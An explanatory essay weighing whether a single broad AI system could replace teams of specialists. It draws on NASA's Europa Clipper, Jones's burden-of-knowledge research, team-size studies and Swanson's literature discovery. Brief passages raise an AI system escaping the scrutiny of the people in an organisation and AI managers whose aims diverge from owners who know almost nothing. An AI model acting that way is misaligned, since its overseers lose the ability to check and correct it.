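# One mind or a team of specialists: how complex projects bring many fields of knowledge together

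## What it means for one mind to hold many specialties

Large technical projects need knowledge from more fields than one person can master. The people who run them divide the work among specialists, then spend time and money making the results fit together. The economist Benjamin Jones traces this division of work to a growing "burden of knowledge". A single large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has some knowledge of every field. Some people argue that this would give AI an advantage in projects that span many domains, because less would be lost between one expert and the next. Others reply that a well-run team already thinks as a unit, or that good design means no one has to know everything. To judge between these views, it helps to see what time, money and knowledge people lose during integration, and which of these losses an AI system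 would also face.

### A spacecraft with suspect transistors

In May 2024, NASA had nearly finished building Europa Clipper, the probe for a mission to Jupiter's moon Europa with a lifetime cost of about $5.2 billion. Its launch window opened on 10 October. Almost every system on board used MOSFETs, a type of transistor that acts as a small on/off switch for electric current. NASA had counted on these parts to tolerate 100 to 300 kilorads of radiation (the rad is a unit of absorbed dose), but tests for a customer outside NASA had now shown that they could fail at lower doses, SpaceNews reported.

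NASA had to decide whether to launch, and with what changes. Replacing the parts could cost as much as $1 billion and take years, according to *A $5 billion NASA mission looked doomed. Could engineers save it?*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer. Waiting was also a problem because the planned route required flying past Mars in February 2025, although Tom's Hardware noted that backup windows existed until 2026. The engineers also drew up a shortened tour of Europa, which would have protected the electronics but yielded less science.

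The answer came from three fields. Electronics engineers tested every type of MOSFET on board and studied about 200 circuits to find out what a damaged transistor would do in each. Trajectory planners knew that the damage would occur during roughly one day of each 21-day orbit. The third contribution was knowledge of annealing, the process by which a radiation-damaged transistor partly repairs itself, which happens faster when it is warm. The dose at which a transistor fails in the laboratory is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the dose builds up in flight and how well the transistor recovers between exposures. The engineers could now rely on about 20 days of recovery after each day of damage, and could speed the recovery by running some instrument heaters slightly warmer away from Europa. In September NASA cleared the mission with its science plan intact.

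The episode also gives plain examples of four terms that the rest of the argument needs.

An *interface* is a point where two parts of a system, or the work of two groups, must fit together. SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, defines it in *Interface (glossary)* (2025) as "a shared boundary between two functional units". *Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project using Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Vipavetz, Price and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes functional, physical and environmental interfaces. On Clipper, the interface between the route and the electronics is environmental. A NASA presentation compared an earlier planned tour, which had 46 Europa flybys and a total radiation dose of 2.50 megarads, with a later one that had 51 flybys and a dose of 2.88 megarads. A planner who chose the later tour for its extra flybys would therefore give the electronics engineers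 about 15 per cent more radiation to deal with. A shielded vault protects much of the electronics. JPL (the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the mission) had sealed it before the trouble came to light.

Engineers write down what crosses such boundaries. IEEE's *Interface Management* describes interface control documents, which fix signal formats, mechanical tolerances and electrical characteristics. Nobody may change these documents without the agreement of every party whose design depends on them. The radiation rating of the transistors served a similar purpose between the manufacturer and the spacecraft's designers. But such documents can't cover a failure that nobody has thought to test for. The rating failed because, NASA said in July 2024, the industry had not known of the phenomenon and its standard test for qualifying batches of transistors had a gap.

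In a *handoff*, one person or agent passes unfinished work to another, with whatever context accompanies it. Subcontractors, some of them abroad, built electronics for Clipper and delivered them for assembly without a usable record of which transistors were where. When the mission's lead scientist asked how many of the parts the spacecraft used, the project manager, Jordan Evans, did not know for sure. The investigators first estimated almost 900, then about 1,500 two weeks later. In late July they were still missing samples of some types. A European subcontractor then found a handful of old engineering samples, and the last parts arrived from Germany by courier.

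*Coordination cost* is the time, money and quality lost to making separate contributors' work fit together, rather than put into the work itself. On Clipper, it included counting the parts and chasing samples across companies. It also included the work two separate teams, one establishing the facts and the other devising remedies, did to explain their results to each other and to headquarters. Not all of the four months of round-the-clock testing counts, because some radiation tests take weeks, and a single engineer who knew everything about transistors would also have had to wait for them.

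An *integrator* is a person or system that knows enough about every field in a project to decide trade-offs between them. NASA's *SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering*, a chapter of the agency's handbook, gives this job to systems engineers, who balance the contributions of structural, electrical, power and other engineers so that no single discipline dominates the design. The job may carry the title of chief engineer or technical manager, and on a small project the project manager may do it. The trade-offs are often unpleasant. According to the handbook, once a design is cost-effective, lowering the risk at constant cost means giving up performance. The shortened tour was such a trade-off, and the mission's scientists resisted flying if the spacecraft could no longer answer the main scientific questions. Deciding such a trade-off takes much less than mastery of each field. Evans needed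 to understand what the failure of the 200 circuits would do to the mission, but he did not need to be able to design them all.

### One mind, in a practical sense

"One mind" here means a single place where all the relevant knowledge can bear on one decision. The term doesn't imply consciousness or require a single body or computer. A library doesn't qualify, although it contains every field, because nothing in it makes decisions. For the Clipper decision, a person who understood transistor physics, orbital timing and spacecraft heating would qualify, because a fact from any of these subjects could change their judgement about the others without anyone having to send a message.

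People do find such connections in groups, but with some delay. Joe Stehly, who led the team looking for remedies, recalled being "kind of frozen" at first, and his team came to appreciate annealing only as the work went on. Someone who already knew about both annealing and the long quiet stretch of each orbit might have connected them on the first day, but might also have failed to notice that they were related. The definition requires only that the connection be possible.

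### Weights, context windows and agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the program, called *weights*, until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. The weights hold the model's general knowledge. According to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, this knowledge is a side effect of learning to predict text. The weights don't change in ordinary use, and every copy of the same model uses the same ones.

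The *context window* is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including the user's instructions, any documents supplied, the exchange so far and the answer in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model saw in training. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), early models could take in a few thousand tokens, and the leading ones can now take in more than a million. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Reading this text does not change the model's weights. The model encodes the text in temporary internal states, which *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls activation memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that these states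 usually last for one session and may not carry over to the next.

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task in steps and uses tools. The model writes out an action, such as opening a file or running a calculation. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context window, and the model takes that result into account when choosing its next action. A hundred agents can run on one set of weights at once, each with its own context window.

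All copies of a model share the general knowledge in its weights, but each copy has its own context window, which holds what it knows about the current project. If agents had run the Clipper investigation, each could have drawn on the physics of annealing and the basics of orbital mechanics. Their weights would not have included which batch of transistors sat on which circuit board, because that information was scattered through contractors' records and storerooms. If one agent had found it, the agent planning the heaters would still have lacked it until a message arrived. Shared weights therefore solve the problem of specialists who never learned the neighbouring field, but agents must still tell each other about new findings, such as that morning's test result.

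One agent would have trouble keeping the whole project in view. A context window of a million tokens, divided among 1,500 transistors, holds fewer than 700 tokens on each, about a page of text, with no room left for the circuits, the orbit or the heaters. Anthropic also reports that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, and *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models have more trouble using evidence from the middle of a very long text, even when the window is larger.

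Developers have several ways around the limit. In what Anthropic calls compaction, the model summarises the work so far, and the summary, which may omit details, replaces the full record. The model can also write notes for a later session to read at its start. An outside store of documents can be far bigger than any window, but whatever a search retrieves must still fit in the window, and *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists delays and irrelevant results among the drawbacks. Compaction and notes are handoffs by the definition above, because they pass unfinished work, with whatever context they preserve, to the next session. Even a single agent on a long project therefore has a form of handoff to manage.

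The other route is to train the project's knowledge into the model's weights. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) finds this rarely practical because each new body of knowledge needs its own training run, which is slow and has to start again whenever the knowledge changes, as it did on Clipper when the count of suspect parts rose by two thirds in a fortnight. According to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), facts added this way also compete with what the model learned earlier and may work in one direction only, so that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer what B is. *Encode Once, Answer Many* proposes CLIK, a network that reads a text and directly generates a small set of additional weights from it. If methods of this kind become dependable, the distinction between general and project knowledge will matter less, since engineers could load the same additions into every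 copy of the model, whereas a human team has no comparable way to share what one member has learned.

Having both sorts of knowledge does not guarantee that a model will weigh them properly. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore text in their context window when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* cites studies that found the opposite tendency, so the balance probably varies with the model and the task. In a decision like Clipper's, the published radiation rating would be the sort of fact a model learns in training, and the new test results would be in the context window. An agent that trusted the rating over the results would clear the spacecraft for the wrong reason.

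### Breadth and Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard vocabulary for ways a machine might surpass people, distinguishing three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose "performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, according to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

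Breadth of knowledge doesn't fit neatly into any of these forms. A slow system could have it, although a fast enough mind might acquire it by studying one field after another. The collective form seems closer, since Bostrom's definition mentions many domains, but a collective gets its range from having many members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that such a system does best on tasks that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel, whereas the difficulty in the Clipper decision was in putting the parts back together. A single language model has its range on its own, and running a thousand copies of it would not add any knowledge of physics.

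Whether a broad system fits the remaining category, quality superintelligence, depends on whether it is compared with an individual or an organisation. The guide describes a quality superintelligence as able to do intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice. No individual could in practice have carried out the whole Clipper investigation, so a system that did so would exceed any individual in this sense. But engineers already had all the necessary knowledge between them, and NASA and its partners did solve the problem. Compared with the organisation, a broad system might do nothing new in kind and still reach the answer with fewer meetings.

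If one AI system's knowledge of every field removes most of the work of coordination, that system could take on projects that now require a large organisation, without the cooperation of the many people whose consent and scrutiny limit what such organisations do. Breadth alone would add much less to the power an AI system could gain if most of the coordination work lies in keeping track of the project itself, because many agents working together would have to do that too.

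## How expert knowledge came to be spread across teams

NASA solved the Europa Clipper problem by pooling what specialists in several fields had spent years learning. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), Benjamin Jones explains why one person is unlikely to hold that much knowledge. A factory owner can transfer the factory by signing a document, but every inventor is born knowing almost nothing and must learn what earlier inventors worked out. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones points out that an inventor must first climb the giants, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows.

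Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years to invent, or by learning a narrower subject, which makes them dependent on other people. Jones illustrates this dependence with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to the historian Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who could.

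### The model step by step

Jones pictures the knowledge behind an area of invention, such as aircraft or drugs, as a circle. An inventor chooses a share, *b*, of the circle to master. The depth of knowledge, *D*, is how much there is to learn in the whole circle, so the inventor learns *b* × *D*, at a cost of that amount raised to a power ε. People who master a larger share have ideas more often. But carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the entire circle, so someone who covers a quarter of it needs three partners. In general, a team has 1/*b* members, rounded up.

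As technology advances, incomes rise. Inventors spend a constant fraction of their lifetime income on education, so each generation learns more. But depth also rises, in proportion to the economy's productivity raised to a power δ. Expertise narrows if δ is greater than 1/ε, that is, if the amount to be known grows faster than the amount each person learns. For example, if ε is 1 and δ is 1.5, then when productivity doubles, each inventor learns twice as much, but the circle holds 2.8 times as much. An inventor who once covered half of the circle now covers about 35 per cent, so covering all of it takes a team of three instead of two.

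Depth could grow more slowly than this. In the 2005 working paper that preceded the published article, Jones allowed for new ideas that replace or simplify old ones, which might leave later generations with less to learn. Whether the burden is growing therefore has to be tested with data.

Less obviously, the model also predicts that inventors spend the same time in education however deep their field is. People avoid fields where incomes are too low to justify the cost of entry, until expected incomes are equal across fields. Inventors with equal incomes then choose the same amount of education, and those in deeper fields cope with the additional knowledge by specialising more and working in larger teams.

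### What patents show

Jones tested these predictions on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patent records don't give dates of birth, so he wrote a program that looked up 224,152 inventors on a public-records website and found a unique match for 56,281. The matched inventors were not a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialisation also hold among them.

| Measure | How Jones measured it | Trend |
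|---|---|---|
| Team size | Number of inventors on a patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, up 35% |
| Age at first invention | Age at first patent, among people who first appear between 25 and 35 | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Specialisation | How seldom a solo inventor's next patent falls in a different technical class | Up about 6% per decade |

The growth in teams is the best supported of these results, since it appears in all 36 technical categories. The rise in age is modest, at about one year every fifteen years. The specialisation figure covers only people who filed two solo patent applications within three years of each other. Jones had good reason to use solo patents, because a patent with several inventors doesn't show which of them knew what. But his direct evidence of growing specialisation therefore comes from people who worked without a team, at least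 on those patents.

The differences between fields fit the model well. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet inventors' average age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones also estimated how much earlier knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, even within the same technical category. Among the patents with the highest counts, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with about one extra inventor.

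### Other reasons for teams to grow

Academic research shows the same growth. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) cites a 2007 study by Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi, which found that teams grew over the second half of the twentieth century in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 social sciences and 24 of 27 fields in the arts and humanities. Team papers also came to be cited more than solo papers, by a growing margin. A trend this general could have several causes. To the extent that they have nothing to do with knowledge, an all-knowing AI system would need partners about as much as people do.

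Cheaper travel and communication make it easier to work with distant colleagues, which would enlarge teams even if nobody became more specialised. Costly equipment, such as a particle accelerator, brings many researchers to one machine. Authorship customs have also changed, and some people who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements are now listed as authors. Academics under pressure to publish may also join several projects to spread their risk. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang add that firms influence the size of inventors' teams because they affect who can work with whom.

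Jared Franz's *Big Ideas or Specialization* offers an explanation closer to Jones's. Team size depends on how much knowledge an idea requires relative to how much each person has. Jones argues that each person's share is shrinking, while Franz suggests that inventors may be having larger ideas, which connect distant fields and so require more kinds of expertise. Larger ideas alone would not make solo inventors less likely to change fields, so the trend towards specialisation supports Jones's explanation, but both things could be happening. The difference would hardly matter for a system that knew every field, since it would have the necessary knowledge either way.

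Mathematics helps separate these causes because it needs little equipment. Wuchty and his co-authors found that the share of mathematics papers written by teams rose from 19 to 57 per cent, and the average number of authors from 1.22 to 1.84. Equipment is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in this field, but cheaper communication and changing customs could.

### The sudden arrival of Soviet mathematics

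Agrawal and colleagues studied a case in which the stock of knowledge grew suddenly for political reasons. Soviet mathematicians led the world in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, but their government restricted travel, publication abroad and access to foreign journals. Around 1990, their work became widely available in the West. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, told the New York Times in 1990 that he had asked everyone in America who might help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. A Soviet mathematician then told him that his own colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

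If Jones is right, teams should have grown faster in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong, because mathematicians there suddenly had more to learn. The economists compared the three subfields with the largest Soviet contribution and the three with the smallest, using 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010. They left out papers with Soviet authors, so that new collaborations with Soviet mathematicians would not inflate the result.

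The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in the Soviet-rich subfields, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the Soviet-poor ones. After adjusting for differences between subfields and years, the economists estimated the extra growth in the Soviet-rich subfields at 8 per cent. The gap between the two groups had been stable for twenty years before 1990. Email is unlikely to have widened it, because email would have had to favour the Soviet-rich subfields from that date on. Western authors in those subfields also began to cite more Soviet work and specialised more, publishing in 7 per cent fewer sub-areas relative to authors elsewhere.

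When the economists followed the same individuals over time, the number of sub-areas fell by only 1 per cent, compared with 6 per cent among mathematicians at the start of their careers. This is roughly what Jones's model implies, because his inventors choose their breadth when they train, and established researchers have already chosen.

Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, and Borjas and Doran found that their arrival reduced the output of American mathematicians working on the same subjects. Competition for jobs probably doesn't fully explain the move into teams, because Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern in Japanese journals, and Japan received no notable influx of Soviet mathematicians. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), the published version of their paper, also reports the effect outside the United States.

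This is the best evidence that more knowledge causes larger teams, but the influx of Soviet ideas explains only part of their growth. Teams in the Soviet-poor subfields, which had no comparable influx, still grew by 0.29 authors, about two thirds of the rise in the Soviet-rich ones. Email, authorship customs and the ordinary growth of knowledge may each explain some of that increase. When the economists rank all 33 subfields by their Soviet contribution instead of comparing groups, the estimated effect stays positive but is no longer statistically significant.

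### Do larger teams produce less original work?

Teams of specialists might produce less original work than a single person with broad knowledge. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and reported that larger teams tended to produce less disruptive work. Their disruption index measures whether later researchers treat a paper as a fresh start or as an addition to what came before. Let *i* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. The score is (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*), and runs from −1 (least disruptive) to 1 (most disruptive). A paper that introduced a new model of how systems reach a critical state scored 0.86. A paper reporting the experimental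 creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, which physicists had predicted decades earlier, scored −0.58, although the two papers received similar numbers of citations.

Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. The most disruptive 5 per cent of papers included 8.6 per cent of solo papers but 1.4 per cent of papers with ten authors. The pattern largely persisted when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in smaller and larger teams, so a preference among original people for working alone does not fully explain it.

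Critics have since focused on the index itself. Larger teams cite more references, so a later paper is more likely to share one of them, which lowers the score. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for this and for the general growth in citations, and found that disruption rose with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and 25. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that their critics had counted citations for only five years, while work by small teams often takes longer to gain attention. With ten years or more of citations and the same adjustments, disruption again fell as team size grew.

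Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, tested two other approaches on 47 million papers. First, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted two years of citations or thirty. They also devised a score that compares a paper with one reference at a time, so that a long list doesn't automatically lower the result. This score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it identified prize-winning and other celebrated papers much more reliably than the old index.

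Neither approach settles the matter. Deleting references raises a paper's score, and only the larger teams had theirs deleted, so the correction may go too far. Huang and Xie themselves treat the correction as a diagnostic. The new score's formula also tends to favour highly cited papers, and larger teams receive more citations. The technical dispute stems from a disagreement about what a long reference list means. If large teams cite more because they build more on earlier work, then correcting for the length of the list removes part of what the index should measure. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes this as a dilemma, since leaving the length uncorrected risks a different bias. Because it is still disputed whether the effect is positive or negative, it is weak support for the idea that a single mind would be more original than a team.

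### A system that doesn't have to learn each field anew

Jones attributes the division of knowledge to the limits of human learning. People absorb information slowly, have limited capacity and die, and their successors have to start again. A developer can train a language model once and then run many copies of it. In Jones's model, a system that mastered the whole circle of knowledge would have a *b* of 1 and could carry out its ideas without partners. Slow learning would then no longer be a reason to divide up knowledge.

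This holds only if the system reaches the frontier in every field. Jones's inventors know their part of the circle in full depth, and an introductory knowledge of the whole circle would not let them do without Faggin. People would still need teams for other reasons, such as sharing equipment or doing several jobs at once.

Jones's theory doesn't deal with lost context or misunderstandings between specialists, because his model assumes that teams form and work at no cost. In the model, a broad mind has an advantage because it has more ideas. Any benefit from needing less coordination would be additional, and his patent data cannot show how large it would be.

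Some researchers expect AI to shrink teams. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best team size falls as AI agents improve, because each person can do more with their help and the added coordination outweighs what another person would contribute. This prediction rests on the model's assumptions, and the evidence from actual teams is more mixed.

The most direct evidence comes from Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*. They studied 117,211 papers published in the journal PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025, each with a statement of which author did what. The number of kinds of task per author, typically just over three, was rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It then fell, and by 2025 it was 0.08 below its 2022 level. One might expect it to have kept rising if language models had begun to lift the burden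 of knowledge, because each researcher could then take on more of a project. A smaller share of each team also worked on each task, with a fall of 2.7 percentage points for writing and 2.6 for ideas and methods.

Bianchini and Coroama suggest that chatbots let researchers do tasks without occasional advice from a colleague, and make handoffs easier by explaining code or summarising earlier decisions. Researchers can then do more kinds of work, but in practice they do fewer. On this reading, AI has so far made the work easier to divide, but has not yet concentrated it among fewer people. Average team size did fall slightly, from 6.6 authors in 2018–19 to 6.2 in 2024–25, but Bianchini and Coroama don't attribute this to AI.

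The changes are small, and the study has no comparison group of scientists without access to language models. Bianchini and Coroama also could not see who used the models. They found that the changes were concentrated in newly formed teams, while groups that had already published together changed little. This fits their suggestion that habits slow reorganisation, so AI may eventually change teams more than it did in the first years of chatbots.

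Having a narrower role on a paper is also different from having narrower knowledge, which is the subject of Jones's theory. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) examines knowledge more directly. It finds that teams have grown and papers' topics have narrowed, but papers still cite a wide range of work. Researchers with more experience in a paper's main subject also tend to have more impact, so deep specialisation still seems to be an advantage.

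## The case for one mind that holds every field

Jones's model gives a broad mind an advantage even though it assumes that teamwork takes no extra time or effort. The people who expect the most from broad AI systems think that teamwork takes a lot of both, and that such a system could avoid most of it. They make four claims, each of which could be true without the others: developers can copy a whole expertise at once, one mind can decide trade-offs between fields, work can be handed off without losing anything, and a mind that knows every field will see connections that no specialist would.

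### Copying a whole expertise

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AI systems do every job, including management. He assumes these systems can do almost anything a person can. Google could then run a million copies of an AI engineer as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated programmers. Since Google would pay for the training once and use it in thousands of copies, it could afford to give each copy the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together.

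In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar system. He defines "powerful AI" as a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Fortune (2026) reports that he predicts there will be enough computing power by about 2027 to run millions of instances of such a model, which he compares to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. But his definition also allows for several interacting models, so he isn't committed to a single mind.

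Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on AI, believes that OpenAI's GPT-4 knows far more than any single human. Fortune (2023) reported his estimate as "hundreds of times more", and in a 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said "thousands of times more". Knowledge has no agreed unit, so these figures are best read as impressions.

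They also describe range but barely cover depth. According to the transcript in Ludditus' *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton told the comedian Jon Stewart that a friend who knew a subject well would probably still be a bit better at it than a language model. That gap could matter a great deal on a project that needs a specialist like Faggin.

### Deciding trade-offs in one place

Patel thinks copying AIs would change management even more than engineering. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees filtered reports and attends the most important meetings, but he can't follow every decision across hundreds of teams. Patel imagines replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI Pichai. The copies would review every change to the code and set the strategy for every product, and a central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything they saw. Google could then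 operate much more like "the product of a single mind".

For example, one of Europa Clipper's two planned tours had more flybys than the other but also more radiation. In a human organisation, scientists know what a flyby is worth, electronics engineers know what the radiation will do, and someone has to choose a tour after hearing a summary from each group. A mind that fully understood both subjects could weigh the extra flybys against the extra radiation directly. It could also look for a third tour that neither group would have thought to propose.

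Some of the benefit Patel describes depends more on motives than on knowledge. He expects the copies to pursue the company's interests, whereas employees may put their own interests or their department's first. But a system could understand every field and still have aims that differ from its owners'. Patel expects this problem to get worse at the top of the firm, where AI managers would know everything and shareholders almost nothing.

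Patel is only 25 per cent sure that his picture is roughly right. The firm he describes would also be partly a team rather than a single mind. He expects many of the copies to be highly specialised, because complex skills probably take up a lot of a model's capacity, while facts take up so little that nearly every copy could store most of them. Mega-Sundar would learn from these specialists partly through explicit summaries, so some handoffs would remain. But the copies would share far more background than human colleagues do and could communicate much faster.

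### What a message can carry

Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because the copies would exchange the numbers inside their networks instead of sentences. Hinton told Bartlett that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. Copies of one neural network can study different material and then average their weights, which transfers trillions of bits. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

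This is true of copies that developers train together. Agents working on a project usually pass each other written messages instead, much as people do. The argument for a single mind is therefore easier to make if one system does all the work.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give this argument a mathematical form. Let *Y* be the right answer to a problem, *C* everything a single mind would have in front of it, and *M* a message that someone writes from *C* for the next person. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that

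*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*).

A message can carry no more information about the problem than its sender had, and it may carry less. Suppose a part has failed for one of four equally likely reasons, two electrical and two mechanical. An engineer whose test record identifies the cause has two bits of information about it. If she writes only "electrical fault", her message carries one bit. A colleague who reads it has to guess between two causes and will be wrong half the time.

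Tran and Kiela also prove that someone with the full record can always do at least as well as someone with only the message. The engineer could write her message, ignore the record and decide as her colleague would, so she has all of his options and some others.

But her colleague may know something she doesn't, such as how much the part vibrated in use. Her message then adds to what he knows, and he may reach a better decision than she could. A single mind is sure to do at least as well as the pair only if it knows everything they both know, so the argument depends on that mind's breadth.

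The inequality also doesn't determine how much information a message loses. If the engineer names the exact cause, her message carries both bits, even though she leaves out forty pages of readings. Messages usually carry less than their senders know because people write in a hurry and can't foresee every question a reader will have, but how much less has to be found by observation.

Small losses of detail at each handoff between groups can add up. A project might go through five handoffs as it passes from concept to design, analysis, manufacture, testing and operation, with a different group responsible for each stage. If each handoff keeps 90 per cent of the relevant detail, 59 per cent remains at the end (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Every group could reasonably feel that it had passed on nearly everything, yet the operators would lack about two fifths of what the first group knew. The 90 per cent figure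 is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. Keeping 99 per cent at each handoff would leave 95 per cent after five, while keeping 80 per cent would leave 33 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every detail is equally likely to disappear at each step and that nobody recovers one. But in real projects, a tester can recover a detail by phoning the designer or opening the original drawings, and a competent writer leaves out the least important details first. Patel also mentions that the bottleneck may help, because a word limit forces the sender to work out what matters.

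The comparison also assumes that the single mind makes perfect use of all the information it is given. Tran and Kiela state this condition and show that their guarantee fails without it. A model that overlooks or misreads part of a long text is effectively working from a damaged copy, and the theorem doesn't imply that this is better than working from a good summary. In their tests, which gave both arrangements the same amount of reasoning, one agent usually matched or beat several, except when the researchers had badly corrupted the text.

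A single agent that has to keep summarising its own work can lose detail in the same way as the chain of groups. Five successive summaries that each keep 90 per cent of the detail also leave 59 per cent. Whether the agent does better than a team on a long project depends on how good its summaries are and whether it can go back to the originals.

### Connections that no specialist would see

Even a team that communicated perfectly might never ask the right question, because each member would know only one part of the answer. Hinton expects models to do better. He told Bartlett that he had tested GPT-4, when it had no web access, by asking why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy, because a hotter heap generates heat faster and a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster.

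Hinton thinks that training pushes models towards such analogies. He estimates that a model has about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the model has to store far more knowledge. It can save space by storing the general idea of a chain reaction once, along with how each example differs. In doing so, he argues, it will find analogies that nobody has noticed. The compost heap is limited evidence for this, because Hinton chose the two subjects himself. Explaining a connection between two given subjects is easier than picking them out from everything the model knew.

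The number of possible connections among fields grows quickly. Among *n* fields there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, so 20 fields have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, while 40 fields have 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. A team with one specialist in each of 20 fields covers every field, but no member has mastered even one pair. Few people become experts in two distant subjects, so most pairs and nearly all triples probably have no human expert. A system that had mastered all 20 fields would have expertise in every combination.

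Two specialists can cover a pair of fields by talking to each other, and most combinations may contain nothing worth finding. The argument for one mind therefore needs evidence that people miss some valuable connections when the knowledge is spread among them.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known evidence comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes what he called "undiscovered public knowledge" as published knowledge buried in separate fields whose researchers are unaware of each other. One field might have shown that A affects B, and another that B affects C. Anyone who read both findings could suggest that A affects C, but if nobody reads both, the idea can go unnoticed for years.

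In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers tighten until the blood stops flowing. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes how Swanson manually went through the titles of articles on this condition and on fish oil. Patients with Raynaud's tended to have thick blood, and their platelets, the cells that help blood clot, tended to stick together. Fish oil contains EPA, a fatty acid that reduces both. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help these patients, and published the medical argument in 1986. He believed nobody had proposed this before.

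Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested the same treatment, and *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) is the full report of their trial. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which. The doctors exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to 46.

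Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, but not those whose Raynaud's came from another illness, such as scleroderma. Eleven of the primary patients had an attack in the cold at the start and then took fish oil. At a later visit, doctors could no longer bring on an attack in five of them, compared with only one of the nine who took olive oil.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early report of the trial as support for his method. The trial does support it, but only modestly, because it was small and the difference between five patients in eleven and one in nine was on the usual borderline of statistical significance. The doctors also had their own reason to try fish oil, since its fatty acids were known to help blood vessels respond when tissue is short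 of blood. They may have read Swanson's paper, but they may equally have reached the idea from within their specialty, in which case it was less hidden than he supposed.

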